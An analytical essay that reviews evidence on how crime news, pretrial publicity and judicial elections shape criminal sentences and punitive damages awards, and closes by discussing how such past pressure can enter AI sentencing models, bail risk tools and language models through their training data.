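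Sentences were on average 86 days longer after an evening with at least one crime story. That is a 2.4 percent increase on the average sentence of about ten years. Because sentences come in whole years, this is the result we would see if about one defendant in four got an extra year and the rest got nothing extra.

As a check, Philippe and Ouss looked at news on the day after the verdict, which could not have influenced it, and found no significant relationship. The effect also held in trials lasting more than one day, where the court had chosen the jurors before the relevant broadcast, so it did not come from lawyers picking different jurors after a night of crime news. In the 25 counties that supplied data on acquittals, convictions did not rise after crime stories, perhaps because a report about one crime makes another crime seem more serious without making the evidence look stronger.

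The effect faded almost at once, and news from two evenings before the verdict made no difference even when the trial was already under way. Similarly, in a national survey of about 50,000 people, respondents more often said they felt unsafe in their neighborhood the day after crime stories, but earlier stories had no effect on their answers. Stories about strikes, natural disasters and unemployment did not change sentences, so the effect probably did not come just from jurors being in a bad mood.

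Stories about miscarriages of justice had the opposite effect, each shortening the next day's sentences by about 40 days. But at least three-quarters of these stories concerned the Outreau affair, in which false testimony led courts to convict about a dozen innocent people of sexually abusing children. Philippe and Ouss therefore found that reminders of one notorious scandal made jurors more lenient, and stories about more ordinary mistakes may not have the same effect.

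### Three months, or 24 days per story

The economists Philippe and Ouss (2018) report in a journal article that sentences are three months longer after coverage of crime. Their earlier policy brief, *The impact of the media on court decisions* (2016), reports effects that seem much smaller, with sentences 24 days longer for each crime story and 37 days shorter for each story about a miscarriage of justice.

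The figures differ mostly because they measure different things. The three-month figure (86 days) comes from comparing evenings with any crime coverage to evenings with none. The 24-day figure is the average increase for each additional story, and in the 2017 version it becomes 26 days when stories about trials and legislation are left out.

Evenings with any crime stories had about two on average across both channels. At 26 days each, two stories would add 52 days, well short of 86. The gap arises because the first story accounts for nearly all of the effect. When Philippe and Ouss estimated both parts together, any crime coverage added 77 days and each story added only 5 more, an amount they could not distinguish from zero. With two stories, that comes to 87 days.

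Sentences responded to whether crime was in the news at all, so "three months" is the better summary of the French result. The figure per story is misleading for evenings with a lot of crime news, because it suggests that ten stories would add most of a year to a sentence.

### Jurors and professional judges

Philippe and Ouss argue that professional experience protects judges from this kind of news. They compare the jury courts with French courts without jurors: the corrections courts, which try less serious offenses, and the juvenile courts, which try felonies by defendants under 16. The table gives their estimates, with the changes and margins also converted to percentages of the average sentence. As before, the margin is about two standard errors in either direction.

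| Cases | Who decides | Average sentence (days) | Change after crime news (days) | Change (%) | Margin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult felonies | Jurors and judges | 3,656 | +86 | +2.4 | ±1.3 |
| Severe misdemeanors | Judges only | 596 | +2 | +0.3 | ±1.6 |
| Juvenile court felonies, mostly under 16 | No jurors | 800 | +35 | +4.3 | ±7.2 |
| Juvenile felonies in criminal court, mostly 16 and over | Jurors and judges | 2,068 | +147 | +7.1 | ±6.7 |
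| Felonies at age 15 | No jurors | 980 | +68 | +7.0 | ±13.1 |
| Felonies at age 16 | Jurors and judges | 1,799 | +108 | +6.0 | ±7.1 |

The best evidence on professional judges comes from 35,358 sentences for severe misdemeanors, where crime news made almost no difference. Philippe and Ouss describe this as a well-estimated zero. Measured in days, the effect on jury sentences is much larger, but much of that gap exists because misdemeanor sentences are so much shorter. In percentages, the margins of error overlap, and the difference between the two estimates is only just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The juries and judges also dealt with different offenses.

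Defendants aged 15 and 16 should offer a fairer comparison, because they commit similar crimes but only the 16-year-olds face jurors. The sentence increase is larger in days for the 16-year-olds, but slightly larger as a share of the average sentence for the 15-year-olds. Both estimates are too rough to prove anything, and this comparison does not support the idea that professional judges are less sensitive.

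Philippe and Ouss also found no effect of the previous night's news in appeal trials, where the judges and lawyers usually have more experience. A lack of jurors cannot explain this, because appeal juries had twelve jurors instead of nine. Those jurors already knew what sentence the first court had given, so the news may have influenced them less.

A panel of professional judges may also be less likely to include someone who saw the news, because it has fewer members than a jury. Philippe and Ouss calculate that on evenings with larger audiences, there was a 91 percent chance that at least one of nine jurors had watched. If judges watch as often as jurors, the chance for a panel of three judges is only about 55 percent. A court of professionals could therefore show a smaller effect even if each judge reacted to crime news as a juror would.

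Some evidence suggests that professional judges resist irrelevant crime news, but it does not cover news about the judges themselves. Training may help judges ignore television news of an unrelated murder, but elected judges can still lose their next election. In Lim and colleagues' study, American judges who ran in nonpartisan elections, also professionals, gave longer sentences when newspapers covered them more.

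### Coverage of the defendant's own case

Neither study shows how jurors are affected by reading news coverage of the defendant before the trial. This coverage, called pretrial publicity, can include details the court will not allow as evidence, such as a confession the police obtained illegally. Its effect is hard to study in real trials because cases that attract reporters differ in other ways from cases that don't. Most researchers instead give mock jurors different articles and then show them all the same trial.

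The experiments generally find that publicity affects judgments of guilt. According to The Jury Expert (2014), which relies on a 1999 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) by Steblay and colleagues, jurors who see negative publicity are more likely to find the defendant guilty than jurors who see less of it or none. Another meta-analysis, *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, combined 98 results and found that stories against the defendant increased perceptions of guilt, while stories in the defendant's favor reduced them. The size of the effect depended on the type of crime, whether the case was real, and whether researchers measured individual jurors or whole juries.

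In Ruva, Guenther and Yarbrough's *Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity*, mock jurors read articles that were negative, positive or unrelated to the case, then watched a videotaped murder trial a week later. The publicity affected their verdicts, their anger and how credible they found the defendant. It also affected predecisional distortion, in which jurors interpret new evidence as favoring the side they already prefer. For example, a juror who has read that the defendant is violent may hear a witness's ambiguous answer as further proof of guilt.

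The effect therefore lasted at least a week, whereas the French news effect disappeared within a day or two. One likely reason is that a story about the defendant becomes relevant again when the trial begins. An opinion about the defendant can also shape how a juror hears each witness, while a story about an unrelated crime has no connection with the testimony.

Mock jurors usually decide alone, but real juries deliberate, and courts often assume that discussion will reduce bias. Ruva and Coy, in *Your Bias is Rubbing Off on Me*, tested this assumption with 495 people in 96 mock juries. The trial was based on the real case of a babysitter charged with murdering a nine-month-old boy. Some jurors read stories against the defendant, some read stories against the prosecution, and others read nothing about the case. In some juries everyone had the same exposure, while others mixed jurors who had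 read about the case with jurors who had not.

In Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder*, jurors who had read stories against the defendant were the most likely to vote guilty before deliberation, and those who had read stories against the prosecution were the least likely. Deliberation made both the unexposed jurors and those who had read stories against the defendant more lenient, and the two groups' verdicts afterwards did not differ significantly.

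Publicity that favored the defendant had a more persistent effect. According to the University of South Florida, juries whose members had all read stories against the prosecution always acquitted, while juries that had read only stories against the defendant convicted 38 percent of the time. In mixed juries, people who had read stories against the prosecution passed their bias on to jurors who had read nothing. Deliberation removed most of the bias that could have hurt the defendant but spread the bias that helped her. This was a single case with juries of about five people, so the same pattern may not hold for twelve jurors in a different trial.

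### How far to trust mock juries, and what judges can do

Many mock trials leave out much of what happens in court. *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions*, a meta-analysis on a different question about juries, lists common weaknesses such as using written transcripts instead of live or filmed testimony, recruiting students instead of a cross-section of the community, and leaving out accurate legal directions. Mock jurors also know that nobody will go to prison because of their vote. A real trial may last for weeks, which gives the evidence more time to outweigh a news article.

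Jon Bruschke, a communication scholar at California State University, Fullerton, thinks researchers and lawyers have exaggerated the effect of pretrial publicity. In the university's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*, he calls the idea of a strong effect "massively overstated". Research on sentencing gives his doubts some support. Philippe and Ouss point out that mock jurors who saw emotional television excerpts of victims' testimony chose sentences 30 percent longer than other mock jurors. The effect they found in real courts was 2.4 percent. The two kinds of publicity are too different to compare directly, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that laboratory percentages apply in court.

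*Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Jurors* (Kerr, 1994) notes that people who say publicity rarely prejudices a trial rely mostly on personal experience and anecdotes. That experience doesn't show that publicity is harmless, because even a judge who has watched many juries has never seen what the same jury would have decided without the coverage. Experiments can make that comparison, although their trials are artificial.

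The simplest remedy is for the judge to ask jurors whether they can set aside what they have read and to instruct them to decide only on the evidence. Temple Law School's *Your Bias Is Rubbing Off on Me* (2019), a commentary on Ruva and Coy's experiment, concludes that such questions and instructions have limited effect. This makes sense if publicity changes how jurors interpret evidence, since a juror who sincerely promises to ignore a newspaper article can still distrust the defendant because of it.

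Teaching jurors about bias has not worked well either. *Trial by Tabloid* (2022) tested an educational video about implicit bias, or bias that people are unaware of. Participants saw the video an average of nine days after the first part of the experiment and then watched a murder trial. Those who had read pretrial publicity were still more likely to convict and found the defendant less credible. A video about publicity might do better, but Philippe and Ouss warn that drawing attention to crime news could make jurors more sensitive to it.

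Courts can try to keep publicity from influencing a verdict by moving the trial or dismissing jurors who have followed the case. American lawyers can question potential jurors about what coverage they have seen, whereas French lawyers in Philippe and Ouss's study could not. Both remedies work less well when a judge decides alone, because a judge often has to learn about evidence in order to exclude it.

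Judges may also openly take a defendant's fame into account. In 2013 a court in Málaga sentenced the Spanish singer Isabel Pantoja to two years for money laundering. Most defendants with no previous convictions avoid jail with a sentence that short, but the court refused to suspend hers and, as Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez recount, said it was making an example of her. The case shows that judges may see publicity as a reason for severity, because a punishment that everybody hears about could deter more people. However, we cannot infer from one case what sentence an unknown defendant would have received.

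### When the news contains real information

The Pantoja case raises a more general objection, which is that judges and jurors may learn something from the news that they have good reason to consider. If so, longer sentences after crime stories would not be a mistake.

The French data contain several tests of this idea. Daily and monthly changes in crime did not track the amount of crime on television, so Philippe and Ouss could separate the two. The effect of the news hardly changed when they accounted for the number of local crimes. Sentences were not longer in counties when more crime was recorded there, and in one version of the analysis they were slightly shorter. The effect of the news also did not depend on local stories. Only about 2 percent of crime reports came from the county where the trial took place, and leaving them out lowered the estimate only from 26 to 22 days per story.

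Only the previous evening's news mattered, and extra stories added little. This pattern also fits poorly with learning, because jurors who were gathering information about crime should have remembered Monday's news on Wednesday and learned more from five stories than from one. The survey respondents reacted in the same way, although they had no sentence to decide and did not know that anyone would question them.

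Even accurate coverage of a defendant's own case can make the trial unfair. A newspaper may correctly report a previous conviction or a confession, and a juror who considers it may be more likely to reach the right verdict. Courts still exclude some true information because using it would be unfair or because the defendant has had no chance to answer it. Publicity exposes jurors to that information without either side being able to challenge it.

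The objection is strongest for coverage of judges, because it informs voters, who are entitled to know how an elected official does the job. If the coverage were balanced, judges might be giving longer sentences simply because their communities wanted them. But if voters mostly hear about leniency, as Huber and Gordon argue, the coverage may lead judges to give longer sentences than well-informed voters would choose.

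Philippe and Ouss's French study measured how jurors reacted to one evening's news, so it cannot rule out slower effects. Over whole years, the number of crime stories did rise and fall with the number of crimes, so viewers may learn something real about crime from television in the long run. But the jurors had been watching crime stories all their lives, and years of heavy coverage could also raise the level of sentences without showing up in a comparison between one day and the next.

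## How anger becomes a sum of money

A French juror reacting to last night's crime story chooses a prison sentence in years, and everybody has some idea of what a year in prison means. American jurors setting punitive damages choose a dollar amount, usually without knowing what other juries have awarded. In the 1990s, two Alabama juries heard identical cases against BMW in the same court, before the same judge. One awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none, according to Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages*, a summary of a book of jury experiments. The plaintiff who won the $4 million had bought a repainted car as new, for which the jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation.

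Experiments suggest that equally angry jurors can differ by millions of dollars in what they award, so the gap between the two awards may not mean that one jury was furious and the other was not.

### Agreement about outrage, disagreement about dollars

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) explained this with an "outrage model" in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*. A juror hears what a company did and feels more or less outraged, depending on social norms about how companies should behave. Based on that outrage and the harm to the victim, the juror judges how severely the company deserves to be punished, and then has to express that judgment in dollars. The model predicts that people will mostly agree on how outrageous the conduct was and how severely to punish it, but will disagree on the dollar amount.

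Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) describe the experiment in more detail in *Assessing Punitive Damages*. They paid 899 registered voters in Travis County, Texas, $35 each to read ten short accounts of a customer suing a company over an injury. They varied the size of the company and, in four of the cases, the seriousness of the injury, which made 28 versions in all. Participants had to assume that the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation. On a scale from 0 to 6, one group rated how outrageous the company's behavior was and another rated how much punishment it deserved. A third group chose an amount of punitive damages.

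Men and women, rich and poor, and Black, white and Hispanic participants ranked the cases almost identically by how much punishment each deserved. The correlations between groups were between 0.96 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. Women were slightly more severe than men, by about half a point on outrage and a third of a point on punishment.

Sunstein and colleagues then simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random and treating the median as the verdict. They did this for all 28 versions, then repeated it with new juries to see whether a retrial would give similar results. The two sets of verdicts had a correlation of 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollars. In one case of serious harm by a large company, the median award was $2 million, but 95 percent of the simulated juries awarded between $500,000 and $15 million.

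Juries that only rated punishment from 0 to 6 predicted even the community's preferred dollar award better than juries that named an amount. Sunstein and colleagues defined that award as the median among everyone who had judged the case.

A more serious injury did not make the company's behavior seem more outrageous, but it slightly raised the punishment ratings, and the average award rose from about $728,000 to $1.17 million. The company's size had no detectable effect on outrage or punishment ratings. But the average award was about $1.01 million against large companies and $526,000 against medium-sized ones, presumably because jurors thought it takes more money to hurt a bigger company.

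The researchers blame the scatter on the dollar scale, which starts at zero and has no upper limit. Psychologists sometimes use such scales in the laboratory, for example to measure how loud noises seem, and usually first give everyone a reference point such as "call this noise 5". Without one, people choose their own starting points but keep the proportions between noises roughly the same, so one person might call two noises 200 and 500 while another calls them 10 and 25. Jurors get no reference point for punitive damages. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, argue more generally that such dollar answers express attitudes rather than economic valuations.

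### Five jurors with the same opinion

A simple invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose five people all rate one company's behavior 4 out of 6 and another company's 2 out of 6. Each has a personal exchange rate between points and dollars. (Sunstein and colleagues fitted a curve instead of a fixed rate, but the idea is the same.)

| Juror | Dollars per point | Award in the case rated 4 | Award in the case rated 2 |
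|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| B | $50,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| C | $100,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| D | $500,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| E | $2,000,000 | $8,000,000 | $4,000,000 |

Five people can form ten different three-member juries. If each jury awards the middle of its members' three amounts, then in the worse case, the first company's, three juries award $200,000, four award $400,000 and three award $2 million. All five people agree that the second company deserves half as much punishment as the first, but depending on which juries hear the two cases, the second could pay $1 million while the first pays $200,000.

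Suppose hostile news coverage raises everyone's rating of the first company from 4 to 5. Every possible award then rises by 25 percent, which is $50,000 with one jury and $500,000 with another. A juror's exchange rate therefore scales both the award and the dollars that public anger adds to it. Differences in exchange rates also make a 25 percent publicity effect hard to find in real verdicts, because the choice of jurors alone can change the award tenfold. The Texas experiment did not vary publicity, so it can't show how much coverage would change the ratings.

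### Why discussion makes awards larger

*Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) tested whether discussion moves jurors with extreme exchange rates towards the others. The study involved more than 3,000 people in over 500 mock juries. Each person wrote down a judgment alone, and then the jury discussed the case and tried to agree on a verdict.

The juries systematically awarded more than their typical members had favored beforehand, which is the severity shift. In 27 percent of juries, the award was at least as high as the highest amount any member had wanted before the discussion. For a jury of B, C and D in the example above, that would mean starting with a middle figure of $400,000 and finishing at $2 million or more.

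When juries rated punishment on a scale with a top and a bottom, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. For dollar awards, the researchers think arguments for a larger sum are more persuasive than arguments for a smaller one. A juror who wants more money can ask whether a huge company would notice the current figure, while one who wants less may sound as if they are excusing the company. Discussion also made the awards less predictable from one jury to the next.

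In Ruva and Coy's mock murder juries, by contrast, discussion made jurors who had read stories against the defendant more lenient. One possible reason is that criminal jurors can cite the presumption of innocence and the need for proof beyond reasonable doubt. A civil jury that has already decided to punish a company has no similar rule favoring a low award.

### Objections to the experiments

Sunstein and colleagues admit that their Texas participants, unlike real jurors, read short summaries and heard no witnesses or lawyers. In a real trial, lawyers can exclude some potential jurors with extreme views. Jurors also hear how much the plaintiff is asking for, and they have usually just calculated the compensation themselves. Either number can act as an anchor, a figure that pulls later judgments towards it. Anchors could make awards more similar if every jury used the same one, or less similar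 if the anchor depended on how much each plaintiff's lawyer chose to ask for.

Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently* reviews about twenty experiments on punitive damages. Some included deliberation, but all relied on mock jurors too. Exxon paid for the Texas study while it was fighting a multibillion-dollar punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The researchers disclosed this and said Exxon had no responsibility for their conclusions. When the oil spill case reached the Supreme Court, the justices declined to rely on this line of research because Exxon had partly funded it.

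Researchers also dispute what "unpredictable" means. The legal scholar Theodore Eisenberg and his colleagues showed in 1997 that real punitive awards are fairly predictable on a logarithmic scale, which measures errors in multiples. On that scale, predicting $50,000 when the jury awards $100,000 is as bad as predicting $5 million when it awards $10 million. Sunstein and colleagues accept the finding but reply that companies pay in dollars, and that an error of $5 million can be disastrous. Both ways of measuring error seem reasonable to me, and the choice between them depends on whether we care about the typical case or the rare huge one.

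### Real awards by judges and juries

Researchers have the same disagreement about whether judges would set punitive damages more sensibly than juries. The question is hard to study because punitive damages are rare. In *The Decision to Award Punitive Damages*, Eisenberg, Heise and colleagues report that they are awarded in about 3 to 5 percent of the trials that plaintiffs win, although the rate is nearly ten times higher among cases where the plaintiff asked for them.

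Eisenberg, LaFountain and colleagues (2002), in *Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages*, examined nearly 9,000 trials from 1996 in 45 of the largest American counties. They found no substantial evidence that judges and juries differ in how often they award punitive damages or in how those awards relate to compensation. Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages*, used the same 1996 data and concluded that juries award punitive damages significantly more often than judges do, and in larger amounts. They also identified 63 punitive awards of $100 million or more, 95 percent of them made by juries.

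*Judges, Juries, and Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Hannaford and colleagues, 2006) added data from 1992 and 2001. Its figures, in 2001 dollars, help explain how the two sides could disagree.

| | Juries | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Trials won by plaintiffs | 9,040 | 2,570 |
| Share with punitive damages | 4.85% | 3.93% |
| Average punitive award | $3.02 million | $0.46 million |
| Punitive awards of $1 million or more | 12.3% | 3.0% |
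| Median ratio of punitive damages to compensation | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Average ratio | 2.90 | 1.60 |

The median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is almost identical for judges and juries, and the typical punitive award from either is a bit smaller than the compensation. The averages differ because juries give more of the very large awards. Eisenberg's group emphasized the typical awards, while Hersch and Viscusi emphasized the very large ones.

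The raw gap still doesn't prove that a judge would have awarded less in the same case, because juries hear more injury cases, judges hear more contract cases, and plaintiffs ask for more money in front of juries. The frequency of punitive damages also varied by type of case, with judges awarding them more often than juries when someone had suffered a bodily injury and less often when nobody had.

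More recent data narrowed the disagreement. In *Judge‐Jury Difference in Punitive Damages Awards*, Eisenberg and Heise (2011) found for the first time that juries systematically awarded more punitive damages relative to compensation than judges did, in trials from 2005. According to Horvitz & Levy's *Research confirms that juries award higher amounts of punitive damages than judges* (2011), Eisenberg and Heise did not accept the obvious explanation that judges were following recent Supreme Court decisions to avoid reversal on appeal.

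The Independent Institute, summarizing a book by the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, reports that judges and juries act more alike than people believe, but that juries seem more open to emotional appeals when the injuries are terrible. Under the outrage model, judges might also make fewer extreme awards because they have seen many verdicts, which gives them something like a reference point, while jurors usually see only one case. Nobody has tested this explanation with judges and juries deciding the same real cases.

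### Elected judges and companies from other states

Elections can affect civil awards even if nobody is angry. A plaintiff usually sues at home, where their friends and family can vote for the judge, while the defendant may be a company based elsewhere. Richard Neely, a retired West Virginia Supreme Court judge, admitted that he favored local plaintiffs and pointed out that such a company might not even donate to a judge's campaign. Trial lawyers do donate, and lawyers on both sides earn more when awards are large.

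In *Court Politics* (1999), Tabarrok and Helland looked for bias against out-of-state companies in states that choose judges in different ways. *Exporting Tort Awards*, their article about the research in *Regulation*, describes more than 7,000 personal injury cases. In states with partisan judicial elections, the average award against an out-of-state company was $652,720, compared with $384,540 in other states. The average award against an in-state defendant was $276,320 in states with partisan elections and $207,957 in other states. Partisan elections were therefore associated with awards about 70 percent higher against out-of-state companies but only 33 percent higher against in-state defendants. The dollar difference between the two groups of states was $199,817 larger for out-of-state companies than for in-state defendants.

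Juries decide most of these cases, but judges influence the result by choosing what evidence and legal theories the jury hears, instructing it on the law and sometimes overruling it. Tabarrok and Helland found little difference between states that appoint judges and states that elect them without party labels. Lim and colleagues found nearly the reverse in criminal sentencing, where newspaper coverage mattered only for judges elected without party labels. Perhaps partisan races depend more on campaign money from trial lawyers.

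Helland and Tabarrok (2002), in *The Effect of Electoral Institutions on Tort Awards*, found that partisan elections had a large effect on awards even after accounting for differences in state law. They used federal courts, where judges have life tenure but must apply state law when they hear disputes between citizens of different states. If plaintiff-friendly law explained the larger awards in states with partisan elections, federal courts in those states should also have made larger awards. Federal juries often come from larger areas than state juries, however, so the judge is not the only difference between the two kinds of court.

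Jurors' local loyalty could also explain some of the bias against outsiders. Sunstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which mock jurors awarded more when the plaintiff lived in their own community. But jurors everywhere presumably have such loyalties, so they do not easily explain why the gap was larger in states with partisan elections.

These averages also depend heavily on a small number of cases. Most awards were similar under both systems, but the partisan states had more awards above $500,000. Because the comparison is between states, it shows a difference in award levels but can't test for an electoral cycle, in which judges would become more generous to local plaintiffs as an election approaches.

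### When newspapers cover civil trials

Newspaper readers mostly learn about lawsuits that plaintiffs won. RAND's *Newspaper Coverage of Automotive Product Liability Verdicts* (1999) examined how several dozen newspapers covered verdicts involving carmakers from 1983 to 1996. The papers published almost nothing about the 259 verdicts for the manufacturer. Among the 92 verdicts for plaintiffs, those with larger awards or punitive damages received more coverage. A juror with no other reference point might remember a few very large awards and treat them as normal, which would raise awards without making anyone angrier. The study did not test whether this happens.

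*Media Influence on Courts* (Lim, 2015) found that newspaper coverage alone had no statistically significant effect on the size of civil awards or on how often plaintiffs won. The study used cases from 1992 to 2005 and measured how liberal each court district was by its vote in presidential elections. According to The Journalist's Resource, a district one standard deviation more liberal gave awards 33 percent larger when newspaper coverage was average. The difference shrank as coverage increased, and where newspapers covered the courts heavily, liberal and conservative districts awarded about the same.

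Publicity therefore seems to have made civil awards more similar across districts. The early draft by Lim and colleagues found the opposite in criminal cases, where coverage made elected judges follow local opinion more closely. This may be because sentences are a campaign issue and damages mostly are not, so coverage of a civil case threatens a judge's reputation for competence more than their chances of re-election. Lim also found no significant effect of having elected judges, which seems to contradict Tabarrok and Helland. But the effect they found mostly concerned partisan elections and out-of-state companies, so it could easily disappear in a comparison that combines all elected judges and all defendants.

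A study from China also suggests that an audience can make courts fairer. Chen, Chen and Yang (2025), in *Women in the Courtroom*, analyzed 6 million civil judgments from 2014 to 2018, a period when courts had to start broadcasting hearings live on a central website. Women were less likely than men to win, but the gap narrowed as courts broadcast more hearings. The finding concerns who won, not how much they received, and comes from a very different legal system.

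### What caps, ratio limits and comparison cases do

Legislatures and courts have mostly tried to control punitive damages by limiting the largest awards. Some states set a maximum in dollars, and others set it as a multiple of the compensation. In the five-juror example, a $1 million cap would reduce the highest possible award in the worse case from $2 million to $1 million and leave the other two, $200,000 and $400,000, unchanged. The highest would then be five times the lowest instead of ten times. The cap wouldn't reduce disagreement below $1 million or raise an award that is too low.

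The effect of a limit based on compensation depends heavily on the ratio. If the plaintiff in the example received $200,000 in compensation, the single-digit limit that the Supreme Court suggested in *State Farm* would allow up to $1.8 million and change very little. A one-to-one limit would reduce every possible award in the worse case to $200,000. This would remove the scatter, but also most of the difference between the two companies, because seven of the ten possible juries would also award $200,000 in the milder case.

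In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the Supreme Court adopted a one-to-one limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages for maritime cases like the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and cut the punitive award from $2.5 billion to $500 million. It did not decide whether the Constitution requires this limit in other cases, though it suggested that "the constitutional outer limit may well be 1:1". In *Variability in Punitive Damages*, Eisenberg, Heise and Wells (2010) objected that the Court had misread their earlier article by treating variation in the ratios as evidence that juries are unpredictable. The median ratios show that ordinary awards are already below one to one, so extending the limit to other cases would mainly affect extreme awards. These still matter, since Del Rossi and Viscusi (2009), in *The Changing Landscape of Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards*, counted 100 awards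 of at least $100 million by the end of 2008.

Sunstein and colleagues propose that juries rate the deserved punishment from 0 to 6 instead of naming a dollar amount. A formula based on a large survey would then convert the rating into the amount that the community would typically choose. In their data, this reduced the error in 25 of 28 cases and roughly halved it in the typical case. In one case where the community's figure was $1 million, the error fell from about $913,000 to $402,000. The method would make awards more consistent, but it would not remove the effect of public anger. If news coverage made the whole community angrier at a company, every jury would give a higher rating and the formula would convert it into a larger award.

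Courts could also keep the dollar scale and give jurors the reference point they lack. Sunstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Michael Saks and his colleagues told mock jurors the typical awards for similar injuries or showed them four similar cases, and awards for pain and suffering varied much less. Critics worry that jurors would copy the figures and end up consistently wrong. Bavli and Mozer tested this in *The Effects of Comparable‐Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering*, a large randomized trial that also covered punitive damages. They concluded that the guidance significantly reduced the variation and added only a little bias.

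Whoever chooses the comparison cases can have a lot of influence over the awards. If the cases come from a period of public anger at an industry, jurors may copy that anger after it has passed. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) found in *Predictably Incoherent Judgements* that people compare a case mainly with others of the same kind, so their judgments can make sense within one category but not across categories. A court that shows jurors only awards for dangerous products could get consistent punishments for those products that still look absurd next to its punishments for fraud.

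## How past public pressure enters an AI system before it hears a case

An AI system can take in past public pressure before anyone gives it a case, much as jurors copy the anger in old comparison cases, but on a much larger scale. The pressure can enter through the outcome the system learns to predict, the text it learns from, or the threshold that turns its score into advice.

### Training a model on past sentences

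Suppose judges in one state give 60 months for a certain burglary just after an election, and the sentence rises evenly to 66 months by the next election, roughly the increase Berdejó and Yuchtman found in Washington. The judges' level is 60 months and their sensitivity is 6 months.

A developer trains a model on all of these sentences but leaves out the dates. Without them the burglaries look identical, so the model gives everyone the average, 63 months, because that is the closest single guess overall. Its sentences no longer vary with the electoral cycle, but they always include half of the six-month increase.

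The model gives a burglar three months more than the judges do just after an election, and three months less just before one. If 100 burglars come to court at regular intervals over the term, the judges and the model both impose 6,300 months in total. The model gives the burglars equal sentences, but the total still includes all the extra prison time that elections caused.

The result depends on which cases the developer uses and whether the model knows their dates:

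| Who or what decides | Just after an election | Just before the next | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 60 months | 66 months | 6 |
| Model trained on all cases, no dates | 63 | 63 | 0 |
| Model trained on all cases, with dates | 60 | 66 | 6 |
| The same model, told that every case comes just after an election | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Model trained only on the last year of a four-year term, no dates | 65.25 | 65.25 | 0 |

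When the model has the date as an input, it reproduces the judges' cycle exactly. But a court can then remove the cycle by entering a date just after an election for every case. Deleting the dates makes this correction impossible.

Even 60 months may include the constant pressure that an electoral cycle doesn't show, and the dates can't reveal that.

The last row of the table shows what happens if the developer has only pre-election cases. Sentences in the final year of a four-year term run from 64.5 to 66 months, so the model learns the average, 65.25, and applies it in every year. A developer could cause this by accident by using a single year of records from a state like Washington, where all trial judges run in the same year. In Pennsylvania, where judges' terms overlap, one year of records would include judges at every stage of their terms, and the average would be close to 63.

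Even if the date is left out, a case number, the judge's name or a recent change in the law can reveal roughly when a case took place, especially to a language model that reads the whole file.

Retraining could also raise burglary sentences over time without anyone choosing to. If judges came to see 63 months as normal and still added up to six months before an election, their sentences would range from 63 to 69 months, and the next model would learn 66.

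### Predicting rearrest instead

Most tools for bail decisions avoid this problem because they predict what happens after a defendant's release, not what a judge would decide, so they don't learn to copy a harsh judge's decisions. NACDL's *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments* explains that the tools count a release as a success if the defendant comes to court and the police do not arrest them again before trial.

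Rearrest depends on the police as well as the defendant. Suppose that in each of two districts, 20 percent of released defendants commit another offense. In the first district, the police catch a quarter of those who reoffend. In the second, a public outcry over robberies has led to a crackdown, and the police catch half. The rearrest rate is 5 percent in the first district and 10 percent in the second. A tool trained on those records would rate defendants like those in the second district as twice as risky, even though defendants in both districts reoffend at the same rate.

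A crackdown can also change the facts that go into the score. Kentucky's 2011 assessment added 7 points if a defendant was charged while another case was pending. A defendant with 8 points from other questions was rated moderate risk, but an earlier arrest in a crackdown could raise the total to 15, which was rated high risk. Failure to appear in court depends less on the police, so it is probably a safer outcome to predict in this respect.

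Judges also affect the data, because a tool can learn how defendants behave before trial only from those who were released. If judges worry about public criticism and release only the safest defendants, the records contain little information about how the others would have behaved if released.

Old data can also carry past conditions into a tool's predictions. In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson call forecasts from data that predates bail reform "zombie predictions." Text-message reminders may help more people come to court, for example, but a tool trained on older cases would still predict that they will miss it. Virginia's developers built their original tool on cases from 1998 and 1999 and later revised it with data from 2005. Florida's developers used 1,757 cases from just three months of 2011.

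Koepke and Robinson's main numerical example is weaker than their argument. The designers of a Colorado tool expected 31 percent of defendants to fall into its two riskiest groups, but in Denver the share was 49 percent in 2012 and 51 percent in 2013. Colorado's big bail reform became law only in May 2013, so it can't explain the gap in 2012. A large high-risk group also doesn't prove that the tool overestimated risk, because the defendants in it may have missed court or been rearrested as often as predicted.

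### What language models learn from text

Besides court records, language models learn from news stories and online arguments about crime, which give a distorted picture of what courts do. RAND found that newspapers almost ignored verdicts in favor of carmakers, and Huber and Gordon argued that publicity about sentences is nearly always about leniency. A model that learned from such text could associate a serious crime with demands for a longer sentence, even if no judge had imposed one.

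Researchers have looked for human patterns in language models' legal judgments by changing one detail of a case and keeping the rest the same. In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to repeat a 2023 mock-jury experiment by Fraser and colleagues. Each model read an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial. The 24 versions varied the defendant's race (Black or White), the defendant's job (dentist or landscaper), the number of accusers (one or five) and the time between the alleged assault and the report (5, 20 or 35 years). Each model answered each version 32 times, for a total of 2,304 responses.

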